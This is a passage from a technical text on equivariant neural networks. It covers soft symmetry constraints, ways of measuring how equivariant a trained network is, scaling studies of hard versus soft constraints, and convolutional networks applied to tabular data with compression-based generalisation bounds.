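In a residual pathway prior, the symmetric weights should have a large prior variance. Finzi and colleagues found that a small variance made results unstable, and that with a large one, the variance of the unconstrained weights mattered less. They set the variance of the symmetric weights to 100,000 for the pendulum and a million for the robots' motion.

The variance of the free weights sets how much evidence it takes to break the symmetry. For the swap layer, giving B a variance of v is equivalent to the penalty λ(w₁ − w₂)² from the first section, with λ = 1/(4v). The default v = 1 gives λ = 0.25, which a handful of examples overrides if the misfit is summed over them. The earlier example used λ = 50, at which 100 examples recover half of the true difference between the weights. Matching it requires v = 0.005. A designer who expects only slight departures from symmetry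 should therefore choose a variance well below 1, or check how the training program scales the misfit.

Kim and colleagues adjust the strengths automatically when several symmetries may hold to different degrees. Every symmetry starts with the same λ. Early in training, they multiply each λ by

(smallest penalty / this symmetry's penalty)^γ,

with γ between 2 and 5. With γ = 2, a symmetry whose penalty is ten times the smallest keeps a hundredth of its strength. On data that were exactly symmetric about the vertical axis only, the λ for that axis stayed at 100 and the other two fell to about 3. The rule only compares the symmetries with one another, so the least broken one always keeps its full strength, and the starting value still has to be sensible.

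Data preparation can break a symmetry before training begins. Kim and colleagues predicted the paths of vehicles from their coordinates. The usual practice of dividing each coordinate by its own spread stretched the axes by different amounts, which broke the rotation symmetry. Dividing all the coordinates by the same number preserves it.

For a single symmetry, the simplest method is to try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, as Rahman and colleagues do for their cut-off. Including both extremes, no preference and a hard constraint, is worthwhile because either may do best. The held-out examples need to cover the conditions in which the network will be used. When the symmetry was broken in Wang's experiments, the softest model fitted the familiar orientations best but carried over worst to new ones, so a test at the familiar orientations alone would have selected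 it.

Rotating the held-out examples safely fills the gap only if the symmetry is exact. If wind acts on a pendulum, rotating a recorded swing also rotates the wind, which produces a swing that never happens. Wang ran into this problem in the simulations with a fixed axis and had to generate new examples at the other orientations instead of rotating old ones.

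## Measuring how equivariant a trained network is

Tuning a soft equivariance constraint requires measuring how far the trained network departs from the symmetry. The same measurement is needed for ordinary convolutional networks, because their hard constraint holds only approximately in practice.

### Aliasing from downsampling

Keeping every second value of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, 1, 1. If the sequence first shifts by one place, the same step gives 0, 0, 0, 0. The outputs differ because of aliasing, in which a pattern that changes too fast for the sampling grid looks like a slower one. Aliasing also makes wheels on film seem to spin backwards.

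Many networks also downsample by moving the window two or more places at a time. As with pooling, only shifts by a multiple of the combined factor carry through exactly. In InceptionResNetV2, a network for recognising photographs, the factor is 60, so Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, expected exact invariance for only one in 60² = 3,600 shifts. They moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and checked whether ResNet-50's label changed. When they cropped the photographs as in training, the label changed in 6% of cases for one software package's version of the network and 14% for another's. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, it changed in 20% and 29%.

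The standard remedy is to blur a signal before discarding samples. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) applied this to max-pooling. Pooling 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the input by one place first gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur between taking the maximum and discarding samples, the two results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 with the strongest blur gave the same label to two shifted copies of an image 2.1 percentage points more often than without it. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur.

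Azulay and Weiss found that blurring only partly solved the problem. When they showed photographs at an unfamiliar size to networks with blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time.

### Aliasing from non-linear functions

If the rest of the network were linear, blurring before downsampling would be enough to keep a final sum over positions unchanged when the input shifts. Suppose a layer blurs a single bright pixel with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeps every second value. The result is 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the pixel and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the next, and both add up to 8. But a ReLU unit with a threshold of 5 responds to the 6 in the second result and to nothing in the first.

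Non-linear functions also cause aliasing without any downsampling. Eight samples on a ring can represent a wave with at most four cycles. Squaring a wave with three cycles produces one with six, which on eight samples looks like a wave with two cycles. If the input moves right by a tenth of a sample, this false wave moves left by three tenths. If the input moves right by a whole sample, the false wave moves left by three. Because it repeats every four samples, this is the same as moving right by one. A test that uses only whole-pixel shifts therefore cannot detect this error. ReLU produces extra waves in a similar way.

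### How padding reveals position

Software usually pads an image with zeros so that a convolution's output is the same size as its input. On a strip of four cells, a detector that copies the value of each cell's right-hand neighbour turns (0, 0, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 1, 0). It turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into all zeros, because the response would fall one place to the left of the strip, where there is no output. Max pooling over the whole strip therefore gives 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, although the inputs differ only in the position of the 1.

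Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5 by 5 detector and global pooling to report whether a patch was in the top-left or bottom-right corner. It was always right, whereas a shift-invariant network could only guess. In deeper networks the border's effect spreads further inward. ResNet-18 could still classify the location 128 pixels from the border, which is farther than any pixel of a standard 224-pixel photograph is from its nearest border. The earlier example of a network that cannot report positions used a ring, which has no border.

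According to *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), padding with zeros adds more information about position than reflecting the image, repeating its edge pixels or wrapping it around. Wrapping treats all positions equally but places unrelated edges side by side. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) uses the position information from zero padding to explain why convolutional image generators can treat corners, edges and interiors differently.

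### Relative error and averages over the group

The simplest measure compares the two sides of the equivariance condition for one input and one transformation:

‖f(g x) − g f(x)‖ / ‖g f(x)‖.

For the alternating sequence, f(x) is 1, 1, 1, 1 and f(g x) is all zeros. Shifting f(x) leaves it unchanged, so the relative error is 1, and the departure from equivariance is as large as the output. Rahman and colleagues use a relative error for linear layers, which has the advantage of not changing when the weights or the input are rescaled.

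The result of a single comparison can depend heavily on the transformation chosen. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) criticises measures that use only two samples per example. It applies Elesedy and Zaidi's averaging procedure to many rotations of each input and measures how much the results vary around the mean. Expressing this variation as a percentage of the loss shows how much of the network's error comes from broken symmetry. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) defines a similar distance from the symmetric average. This distance is the same for every orientation of an input, and adding an exactly equivariant function to the network does not change it.

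### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the effect of very small transformations. Write g_t for a transformation of size t, such as a rotation by the angle t. The Lie derivative is

Lf(x) = d/dt [g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

The expression in brackets transforms the input, applies the network and undoes the transformation on the output. If the network is equivariant, the result does not depend on t and the derivative is zero. For a classifier, whose output should not change, the Lie derivative is the speed at which the outputs change as the image starts to move. The local equivariance error, or LEE, averages its square over the data:

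LEE(f) = average over x of ‖Lf(x)‖² / (number of outputs).

If the derivative is zero for every input and every basic direction of movement, the network is exactly equivariant to all transformations that small steps can reach. Mirror images are not among them. The recipe for a trained network is short:

1. Write a function that moves an image by t, interpolating between pixels.
2. Run the network on the moved image. If the output is itself an image, move it back by t.
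3. Use automatic differentiation, which deep learning software provides, to find the derivative at t = 0.
4. Square the result and average it over outputs and images.

The Lie derivative follows a chain rule, so one can divide the error among the layers. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J (Lh)(x),

where J is the matrix of f's sensitivities to its inputs. Suppose h departs from equivariance by 0.1, f triples any change it receives, and f's own departure is −0.2. The contributions are 0.3 and −0.2, and the total is 0.1. Gruver and colleagues plot the sizes of the contributions, which here add up to 0.5, so the plots show where errors arise but can overstate the total.

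In convolutional networks, much of the equivariance error came from downsampling and non-linear functions. In vision transformers, the largest share came from cutting the image into patches, which is a coarse form of downsampling, and the rest came from the normalisation, dense and attention layers. For ResNet-50, the breakdown was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which suggests that aliasing is the common cause. Gruver and colleagues prove that when aliasing turns a wave with n cycles into one with n′ cycles, it adds an error proportional to (n′ − n)² times the wave's squared strength.

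### What 410 image models showed

Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 pretrained image classifiers. More accurate models had clearly lower equivariance error for shifts, rotation and shearing. Vision transformers and networks like MLP-Mixer were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, but among models of equal accuracy, the designs did not differ significantly.

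Comparisons within model families suggest that scale and training matter more than architectural fixes like Zhang's blur. Adding the blur to ResNet-50 lowered the error, but larger models, more data or better training recipes lowered it more. One of those recipes relies on blending photographs and pasting pieces of one into another, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

The correlation does not show that equivariance makes a model accurate, since more data and better training could improve both. Confidence may also contribute when LEE is computed on probabilities, because the same change in a network's raw score moves a two-class probability about 25 times less at 99% than at 50%. A confident model can therefore look more equivariant. Gruver and colleagues also found the trend when they counted the labels that changed after ten-pixel shifts, so it does not depend on the probabilities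 alone.

They also fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on photographs, on randomly rotated handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.14% of test digits, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's quarter-turn network and 0.68% for the best network with built-in rotations. The result shows that a flexible network can learn the symmetry, but because the transformer was pretrained, it doesn't show how much data this requires.

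### How a test can mislead

Tests with whole-pixel shifts don't detect the aliasing from non-linear functions, and tests with wrapped shifts don't detect the effect of borders. When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested this kind of shift on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It checked the label and also which of 1,300 photographs of the same class the network's features matched most closely. The last column of the table gives the percentage of photographs for which no one-pixel shift changed this match.

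| Network | Accuracy | Same label after a random one-pixel shift | Same match after every one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74 | 94.50 | 46.33 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 83.47 | 97.92 | 65.58 |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | 84.11 | 97.60 | 62.42 |
| AFC (convolutional) | 74.91 | 99.05 | 89.77 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.66 | 99.51 | 94.73 |

AFC is exactly invariant to wrapped shifts, but a realistic shift changed the match for about 10% of photographs. It was the most stable of the four unmodified networks and the least accurate, so stability is a poor guide to accuracy when designs differ. Crop selection scores every crop of a picture by a fixed rule and gives the network only the best-scoring one. Two pictures that differ by a one-pixel shift share most of their crops, so the rule usually selects the same crop from both.

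Measured equivariance depends as much on the test images as on the shift. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label for photographs very similar to the training set, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least similar ones. They concluded that data augmentation teaches invariance mainly for images like those in the training set. Gruver and colleagues found larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and still larger ones on medical images. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers. An equivariance score from the training data is therefore a poor guide to equivariance on unfamiliar data. Wang's dense networks had the same problem at orientations they had not seen in training.

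A network that has learned nothing can also have a low error, since a constant output is perfectly invariant. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) demonstrated this on sets of points with rotation symmetry. The table compares LEE, divided here by the size of the output, with the paper's own measure. Lower means more equivariant in both columns.

| Network | LEE | New measure |
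|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Dense, trained on rotated copies | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Dense, trained without them | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Dense, untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

LEE ranked the untrained network first because its output hardly depended on its input. It ranked the exactly equivariant network last because the calculation used the wrong transformation of the output. The same mistake can occur with a simple detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right one. Rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the detector's output map and reverses its signs. This change is fully predictable, but comparing the output with the rotated map alone gives a relative error of 2.

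### Scores that do not need the output's transformation

Schlesinger and colleagues avoid this assumption by using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of features through the similarities between examples. They compute the similarity between the features of each pair of images, then do the same for rotated copies of the images. If rotating the images changes the features only in a way that preserves lengths and angles, the two sets of similarities match and CKA is 1. The table shows 1 − CKA. A value above zero rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but zero does not prove it.

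However, CKA is barely sensitive to aliasing. When Schlesinger and colleagues subsampled a feature map without blurring it first, the relative equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217, while CKA stayed at 0.999. So CKA is better for finding large departures from equivariance inside a network than for checking whether a blur has prevented aliasing.

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) gives each layer separate scores for equivariance and invariance. The method finds the main spatial patterns in a layer's features for original and transformed images, then matches the patterns that vary together. The equivariance score is the average correlation between matched patterns. The invariance score also requires the matched patterns to lie in the same places. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

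Images were rotated by up to 15 degrees, shifted by up to 5% and rescaled by up to 10%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. This matches the usual network design, which introduces invariance only at the end. Training on transformed copies of the images raised both scores in the deepest layers, equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41.

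In a pretrained vision transformer, by contrast, the equivariance score started at 0.44, rose to 0.59 and ended at 0.47, and the invariance score never exceeded about 0.06. This does not contradict the finding that transformers can be more equivariant, because Gruver and colleagues measured the final output under tiny movements, whereas Lin and colleagues measured the features of the patches under larger ones. Lin and colleagues also left out the class token, the extra item from which such a transformer usually takes its answer. Schlesinger and colleagues found that Lin and colleagues' score drops even for exactly equivariant networks if a rotation mixes the channels.

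### Changing the sampling rate of sound

The same tools work for transformations other than shifts and rotations. In *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network*, Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) studied networks that separate a song into vocals, bass, drums and other sounds. They trained the networks on music with 32,000 samples per second and wanted to predict how much quality would drop at 16,000 and 8,000. They used a small change of sampling rate as the transformation and measured the logarithm of the ratio of the Lie derivative's size to the output's size.

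When the researchers measured equivariance error over the whole network, networks with a lower error lost more quality at the new rates, the opposite of what the score was meant to predict. They then measured only the mask predictor, the part that decides how much of each moment and frequency belongs to each instrument. Its error, computed only at the training rate, rose with the loss of quality at both rates. This result may not carry over to other designs, because the ten networks were variants of one design with different starting filter bandwidths. It does show that an equivariance score needs checking against the performance it is meant to predict.

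## Hard, soft or no constraint as data and compute grow

Many researchers expect built-in structure to matter less as training sets and computers grow. "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the best-known statement of this view. As Lippmann and Hamprecht summarise it, building prior knowledge into a system brings early gains but holds back long-run progress, which comes from scaling up general-purpose methods. Their examples are networks that learn features instead of using hand-made ones, and language models based on attention.

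In vision, the expectation seemed to come true in 2020, when Dosovitskiy and others at Google trained a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but overtook them after pretraining on about 300 million photographs. In the ConViT experiments, the advantage of a convolutional initialization also shrank as the training set grew. Convolution is still used in vision, though. Hölzl and colleagues built their quarter-turn network on ConvNeXt because it rivals vision transformers while remaining equivariant to shifts.

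The most prominent example is protein modelling. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, AlphaFold 2 used a transformer equivariant to rotations and shifts to work out a protein's three-dimensional structure. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced this transformer with a module that works directly on atom coordinates and learns from randomly rotated and shifted examples. They had found that removing most of the old module's complexity lowered AlphaFold 2's accuracy only modestly. The old module's special coordinates for amino acids were also awkward for other kinds of molecule. AlphaFold 3 beat strong specialised methods in all but one category. However, the architecture, the training procedure and the range of molecules all changed together, so its accuracy does not isolate the effect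 of dropping equivariance. Measuring that effect requires comparing similar networks at several scales.

### Constant and widening leads

A network's test error L often falls as a power of the computation C spent on training:

L = F / C^γ.

The exponent γ sets how fast the error falls, and F sets its overall level. If two networks have the same exponent, the ratio of their errors is the same at every amount of compute. If their exponents differ by δ, the ratio changes by a factor of 10^δ with every tenfold increase in compute, so a difference of 0.3 doubles it. If Sutton's argument holds, the network without built-in symmetry should have the larger exponent and eventually reach a lower error.

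Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, tested this on simulated scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. The network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicts them at a third. The symmetry is exact because the direction of gravity is an input that rotates with the scene. They compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections, training them with 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations.

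They modelled the error as A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, which here are small triangles on the objects' surfaces. Training cost is proportional to N × D, and the best split of a budget between the two gives

γ = αβ / (α + β).

The fitted exponent was 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. The equivariant model's error was about half as large at every compute budget. If the fitted exponents were exactly right, the ratio of the standard transformer's error to the equivariant model's would fall from 2.3 to 1.8 over the tested range and reach 1 near 10^27 operations. That is a hundred million times the largest budget in the study, so the two errors may never become equal.

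The best use of extra compute also differed between the two models. According to the fit, with ten times the compute, the standard transformer should be twice as large and trained on five times as many tokens, while the equivariant model should have 4.8 times as many weights and be trained on 2.1 times as many tokens. Scaling both models by the same recipe would put one of them at a disadvantage in a comparison.

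In molecular modelling, equivariant networks widened their lead with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks on 34 million molecules to predict each molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces. All the networks in the table pass messages between nearby atoms. The last column gives the error after a tenfold increase in compute, as a share of the error before it.

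| Network | Geometric information in its features | Exponent γ | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Distances, and vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric objects that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 40% |

The unconstrained network needs about 130 times as much compute to halve its error, while eSEN needs about 6 times as much. On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's error is 2.4 times eSEN's at 10^16 operations and 4.4 times at 10^17. The exponents also differed on a more varied set of 4 million structures that included metal complexes and biomolecules.

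Symmetry alone cannot explain the exponents. GemNet-OC uses only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, a lower degree of equivariance than EGNN's vectors, yet its exponent is larger. Its messages depend on four atoms at once while EGNN's depend on two, and that difference may matter as much as symmetry. Within eSEN, though, more detailed rotating features did improve the exponent.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also note that if symmetry merely reduced the number of dimensions to learn, it should hardly change the exponent, because rotations account for only three of the 60 coordinates of a 20-atom molecule. They leave it to future theory to explain why the exponent changes. Their evidence comes from small models, and the largest eSEN network had 3.7 million weights.

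A larger exponent does not guarantee a lower error on a small data set. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe networks that rotate each atom's surroundings into a standard pose. These networks improved faster with more data than those trained on rotated copies, but the latter could be more accurate when data were scarce.

### Extra capacity, extra examples and penalties

If built-in symmetry only makes learning easier, a larger network might make up for its absence. Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* with Rapidash, a convolutional network for points in space that can be made equivariant to shifts alone or to both shifts and rotations.

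The table gives its error in predicting the dipole moments of small molecules, the share of its generated molecules that were chemically stable, and its score out of 100 for labelling the parts of 3D objects. The last column gives its error in predicting human motion after training on 200 examples.

| Built-in symmetry | Dipole error | Stable molecules | Object parts, usual pose | Object parts, rotated | Motion error |
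|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 22.1 | 81.6% | 85.2 | 31.6 | 5.56 |
| Shifts and rotations | 10.4 | 93.1% | 84.3 | 84.2 | 5.43 |
| Shifts and rotations, with the overall orientation as an input | – | – | 85.4 | 85.4 | 5.73 |

Rotation equivariance helped most on molecules, where the symmetry is exact. The 3D objects all come in a standard pose, so their orientation carries information, and the network without rotation equivariance did slightly better on them. Giving the equivariant network the orientation as an extra input removed this disadvantage. The network also kept its score on rotated objects, because the orientation input rotates with the object.

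Rotation equivariance made each pass through the data about ten times slower, so Vadgama and colleagues widened the shift-only network until a pass took equally long. Its score on object parts rose only from 85.3 to 85.4. Their computing resources were modest, with a nine-hour limit per run in one comparison, so much larger networks might behave differently.

More examples can also replace built-in symmetry, and Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tried to measure how many are needed. The task is to label points in a plane where yes and no regions alternate like the petals of a flower, in a pattern that repeats n times per full turn. Theory predicts that an unconstrained network needs about n times as many examples as one with the n rotations built in. For n = 12, the equivariant network reached 80% accuracy with 400 examples, while the unconstrained one needed 6,400,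 or 16 times as many.

The rate remains uncertain. In a rerun with new random seeds, the equivariant network needed 1,600 examples for n = 12. Adly fitted how the ratio grows with n and found a rate of 1.28, where theory predicts 1, but the interval around it runs from −0.63 to 1.72, and a finer grid of training-set sizes gave −0.82. The evidence is firmer that the wrong symmetry hurts performance. Networks that averaged over the wrong angles did clearly worse than those that averaged over the right ones, and probably worse than networks with no symmetry at all.

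A soft constraint does not necessarily bring the benefits of a hard one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network with an added penalty for its errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent stayed at about 0.14. Each molecule took six times as much computation, so the error at equal compute was about 29% higher. This penalty works much like data augmentation, because it acts on the network's outputs for sampled rotations. Weight penalties such as that of Kim and colleagues need no rotated copies, so they may scale differently.

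### Photographs and pretraining

Photographs rarely have an exact rotation symmetry, and pretrained image networks are easy to obtain. Hölzl and colleagues measured how much data it takes for their quarter-turn ConvNeXt to lose its advantage under these conditions. With random starting weights, it was 10.26 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary ConvNeXt, on average, across nine collections of 3,300 to 262,000 images. The gain shrank as the collections grew. A fitted line puts it at

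52.74 − 9.72 × log₁₀(n)

points for n training images, which gives 13.9 points for 10,000 images, 4.1 for 100,000 and zero for about 267,000.

The break-even point is a rough estimate because it lies just beyond the largest collection, and because leaving out one collection, of aircraft photographs, changes the slope from 9.72 to 6.23 points per tenfold increase. A quarter-turn vision transformer had a similar average gain of 10.54 points over an ordinary one, but its gains were less closely correlated with collection size.

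After pretraining on ImageNet, the order reversed and the ordinary ConvNeXt led by 2.84 points. Pretraining helped the ordinary network most on the collections where built-in symmetry had helped most, so one can largely substitute for the other. The quarter-turn network may trail partly because it has far fewer weights. Its classifier still relied on orientation after pretraining. When Hölzl and colleagues averaged the classifier's weights over the four orientations, accuracy fell by 4.9 points, compared with 9.2 points for networks without pretraining.

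### Why the studies disagree

**Exactness of the symmetry.** On small sets of rigid-body scenes, training on transformed copies made the standard transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one after thousands of passes through the data. But on photographs, random quarter-turns lowered the accuracy of the ordinary ConvNeXt by 7.7 points on average. The laws of motion are the same in every orientation, but photographs are nearly always upright, so rotated copies make an image network learn orientations it will not meet in the test.

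Even when a symmetry is exact, training on transformed copies of the data may not be enough. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of their molecules for 100 passes. Adding rotated copies stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting, but its scaling exponent was still about 0.14, and eSEN's lead over it kept growing.

The image networks that reversed the order were pretrained on more than a million labelled photographs, while the rigid-body and molecular networks started from random weights and were trained only on their own task. Some molecular models without built-in rotation symmetry, such as Orb, are first trained to remove noise from structures. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not study this kind of pretraining, so the widening gap they found may not apply to such models.

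In the rigid-body study, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error and roughly match the equivariant model. But Brehmer and colleagues report that runs with the same operation count could differ tenfold in duration, and that their equivariant code used the hardware less fully. In the worst case, slower code would cancel most of the equivariant model's advantage. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical hardware, and the more equivariant networks still had the larger exponents.

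Better software can remove much of the delay. The first version of the quarter-turn ConvNeXt processed 1,089 images per second, compared with 2,321 for the ordinary network, although it needed less arithmetic. Hölzl and colleagues then reorganised the code without changing the mathematics, and both networks processed about 2,410 images per second.

**Averaging at test time.** Adly trained an ordinary network on the average of its outputs over all n rotated copies of each point. When the network received only one copy at test time, it never reached 80% accuracy for three-fold or higher symmetry. With the same averaging at test time, it matched the equivariant network exactly, because the two then perform the same computation. This is true only of equivariant networks that average their final outputs, not of those that track orientation inside their layers, such as Cohen and Welling's. For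 molecules, averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over rotations improved them only slightly, and the improvement levelled off at about 32 rotations.

These scaling studies compare networks with some built-in structure to networks with more, because even those without built-in rotation symmetry have hard constraints. Brehmer and colleagues' standard transformer is exactly equivariant to any reordering of its tokens. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network uses relative positions, so shifts do not affect it, and it passes messages only between nearby atoms. Its performance fell when they removed the invariance to shifts. A plain transformer that received raw coordinates and had no built-in notion of neighbouring atoms soon stopped improving.

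Practice in molecular modelling is also mixed. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe a growing tendency to relax or drop rotation symmetry because of the computation needed to run and train equivariant networks and the effort needed to develop them. Vadgama and colleagues cite work by Qu and Krishnapriyan in which large networks without built-in rotation symmetry matched or beat equivariant ones. However, the UMA family of models for molecules and materials uses eSEN, an equivariant design.

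Some developers relax a different physical constraint, that forces must equal the negative gradient of the energy, for part of training. Predicting forces separately takes less compute, so a model can learn to predict both energy and forces at first, then switch to calculating forces from the energy during fine-tuning.

### Choosing by exactness, data size and budget

The table gives starting points. Its data sizes come from experiments with photographs and quarter-turns, so they are only a rough guide for other data.

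| Symmetry in the task | Training data | Starting choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, as for molecules and rigid bodies | Any amount | Built-in symmetry, or an ordinary network trained on transformed copies if no fast equivariant code exists |
| Approximate, or true only of small parts | Fewer than about 100,000 examples and no suitable pretrained network | Equivariant layers followed by a final step that can use orientation, or a soft penalty |
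| Approximate | Several hundred thousand examples, or a suitable pretrained network | An ordinary network |
| Absent | Any amount | No constraint for that transformation |

A hard constraint is most valuable when the symmetry is exact and no rotated examples are available for training, as in the June 2026 experiments on unseen rotations. If an equivariant network is hard to train, the designer can relax the constraint temporarily. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) does this by adding a position signal to the network and reducing it to zero during training.

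The budget should include developers' time as well as computing. With a small budget and an approximate symmetry, fine-tuning a pretrained network is usually the cheapest option. The extra engineering for an equivariant network may be worthwhile when the symmetry is exact and the budget is large, especially if the network's lead grows with scale, as it did for molecules.

A pilot run at two data sizes helps to show whether one network's lead over another will last. Suppose an equivariant network has an error of 0.20 with 10,000 examples and 0.10 with 100,000, while an ordinary network has errors of 0.40 and 0.16. The ratio of their errors falls from 2 to 1.6, and if it keeps falling by the same factor with each tenfold increase in data, the ordinary network catches up at about 13 million examples. The equivariant network is therefore the better choice for a project that will have a million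 examples. The ordinary network is probably better for one that will have 100 million, though a third pilot size would make that forecast more reliable.

Each network in such a pilot needs its own tuning. The quarter-turn ConvNeXt, for example, needed a learning rate about three times as high as the ordinary ConvNeXt, so using the same rate for both would have distorted the comparison.

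## Convolutions on tables, where the assumption is false

Like the customer table in the earlier section on checking data, most tables have columns in an arbitrary order, so neither assumption of a convolution holds. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, trained convolutional networks on tables anyway, to find out whether a network designed for photographs also has a simplicity bias that helps when both assumptions are false.

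### Packing columns into pixels

The tables came from OpenML, a public repository, and covered subjects such as flight delays and online clicks. The researchers discarded examples until every class had the same number, so a network could not score well by always predicting the most common class. They turned each categorical column into several yes-or-no columns, wrote each number into one pixel of a one-channel image, and filled the leftover pixels with zeros. A row of 30 numbers, for example, fits into a 6 by 6 image with six zeros. A 3 by 3 window in the top left corner then covers columns 1 to 3, 7 to 9 and 13 to 15, which are grouped together only because of their order in the file.

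They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on these images, using a method by Lotfi and others that keeps the description of the trained network short. Instead of adjusting every weight, training adjusts a short list of numbers z, and the weights follow from

w = w₀ + P z,

where w₀ is the random starting point and P is a fixed random matrix. A computer can regenerate w₀ and P from a short seed, so only z has to be stored. Goldblum and colleagues tried lists of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 numbers and rounded them to a few possible values. A list of 1,000 numbers at four bits each takes 4,000 bits. The ordinary convolutional network in Neyshabur's calculation took 23 million.

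### From a short description to a guarantee

The compressed size gives a generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K_p(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

Here R(h) is the error of the network h on new data, R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples, and K_p(h) is the length of the description of h in bits. If the compressed network takes K bits, K_p(h) is at most K + 2 log₂ K, because the description also has to record its own length. When K is 4,000, the extra term is only about 24 bits.

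For one network chosen before anyone sees the data, the chance that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most exp(−2nε²). Training chooses among many networks, so the permitted chance of failure, δ, has to cover all of them. The bound gives each network a share of δ × 2^(−K_p), which is larger for shorter descriptions, and the shares add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to a network's share and solving for ε gives the formula, including its square root.

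Suppose K_p is 4,000 bits, n is 60,000 and δ is 0.05. The numerator is 4,000 × 0.693 + 3.0 = 2,776. Dividing by 120,000 gives 0.0231, and the square root is 0.152. With 95% confidence, the error on new data is therefore at most 15.2 percentage points above the training error. A network that misclassifies 10% of its training examples would misclassify at most 25.2% of new ones, while random guessing between two equally common classes would misclassify half.

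With 10,000 examples, the same network's permitted gap grows to 37 points. With 60,000 examples and a description of 1,000 bits, the gap shrinks to 7.6 points. A shorter list z tightens the guarantee but makes the network less able to fit the training data, so it makes sense to try several lengths. Picking the best of four lengths adds only two bits to the description.

### What the bound explains

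Goldblum and colleagues report that the bound "nearly matches the test error" on the tables, and attribute the network's performance almost entirely to its simplicity bias. The calculation supports a version of this claim, because it uses the description length and the training error and does not refer to neighbouring pixels. A preference for short descriptions is therefore enough to explain results this good.

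The experiment gives no evidence that the image structure helped. The bound would hold for any kind of network with an equally short description. In a companion experiment, the researchers compressed the labels of similar tables with a small dense network, trained in random subspaces of the same four sizes. On most tables, this took far fewer bits than listing the labels one by one. A tight bound also doesn't mean a low error. A bound of 40% would be close to a test error of 35%, but both numbers would be poor if a dense network or a decision tree made 20% errors on the same table. The bound experiment did not include such a comparison.

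Some of the simplicity also came from how Goldblum and colleagues trained the network. They confined training to at most 2,000 directions, and a convolutional network trained in the ordinary way on the same tables could have learned a function that takes many more bits to describe. The result shows that simple solutions exist and are easy to find, which depends on the tables as much as on the network. They call several of their experiments proofs of concept and acknowledge that the findings may not hold for every data set. They also expect the true simplicity bias to be stronger than they could prove, because their compression is probably far from the best possible.

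### Dense, soft and hard convolution on the same tables

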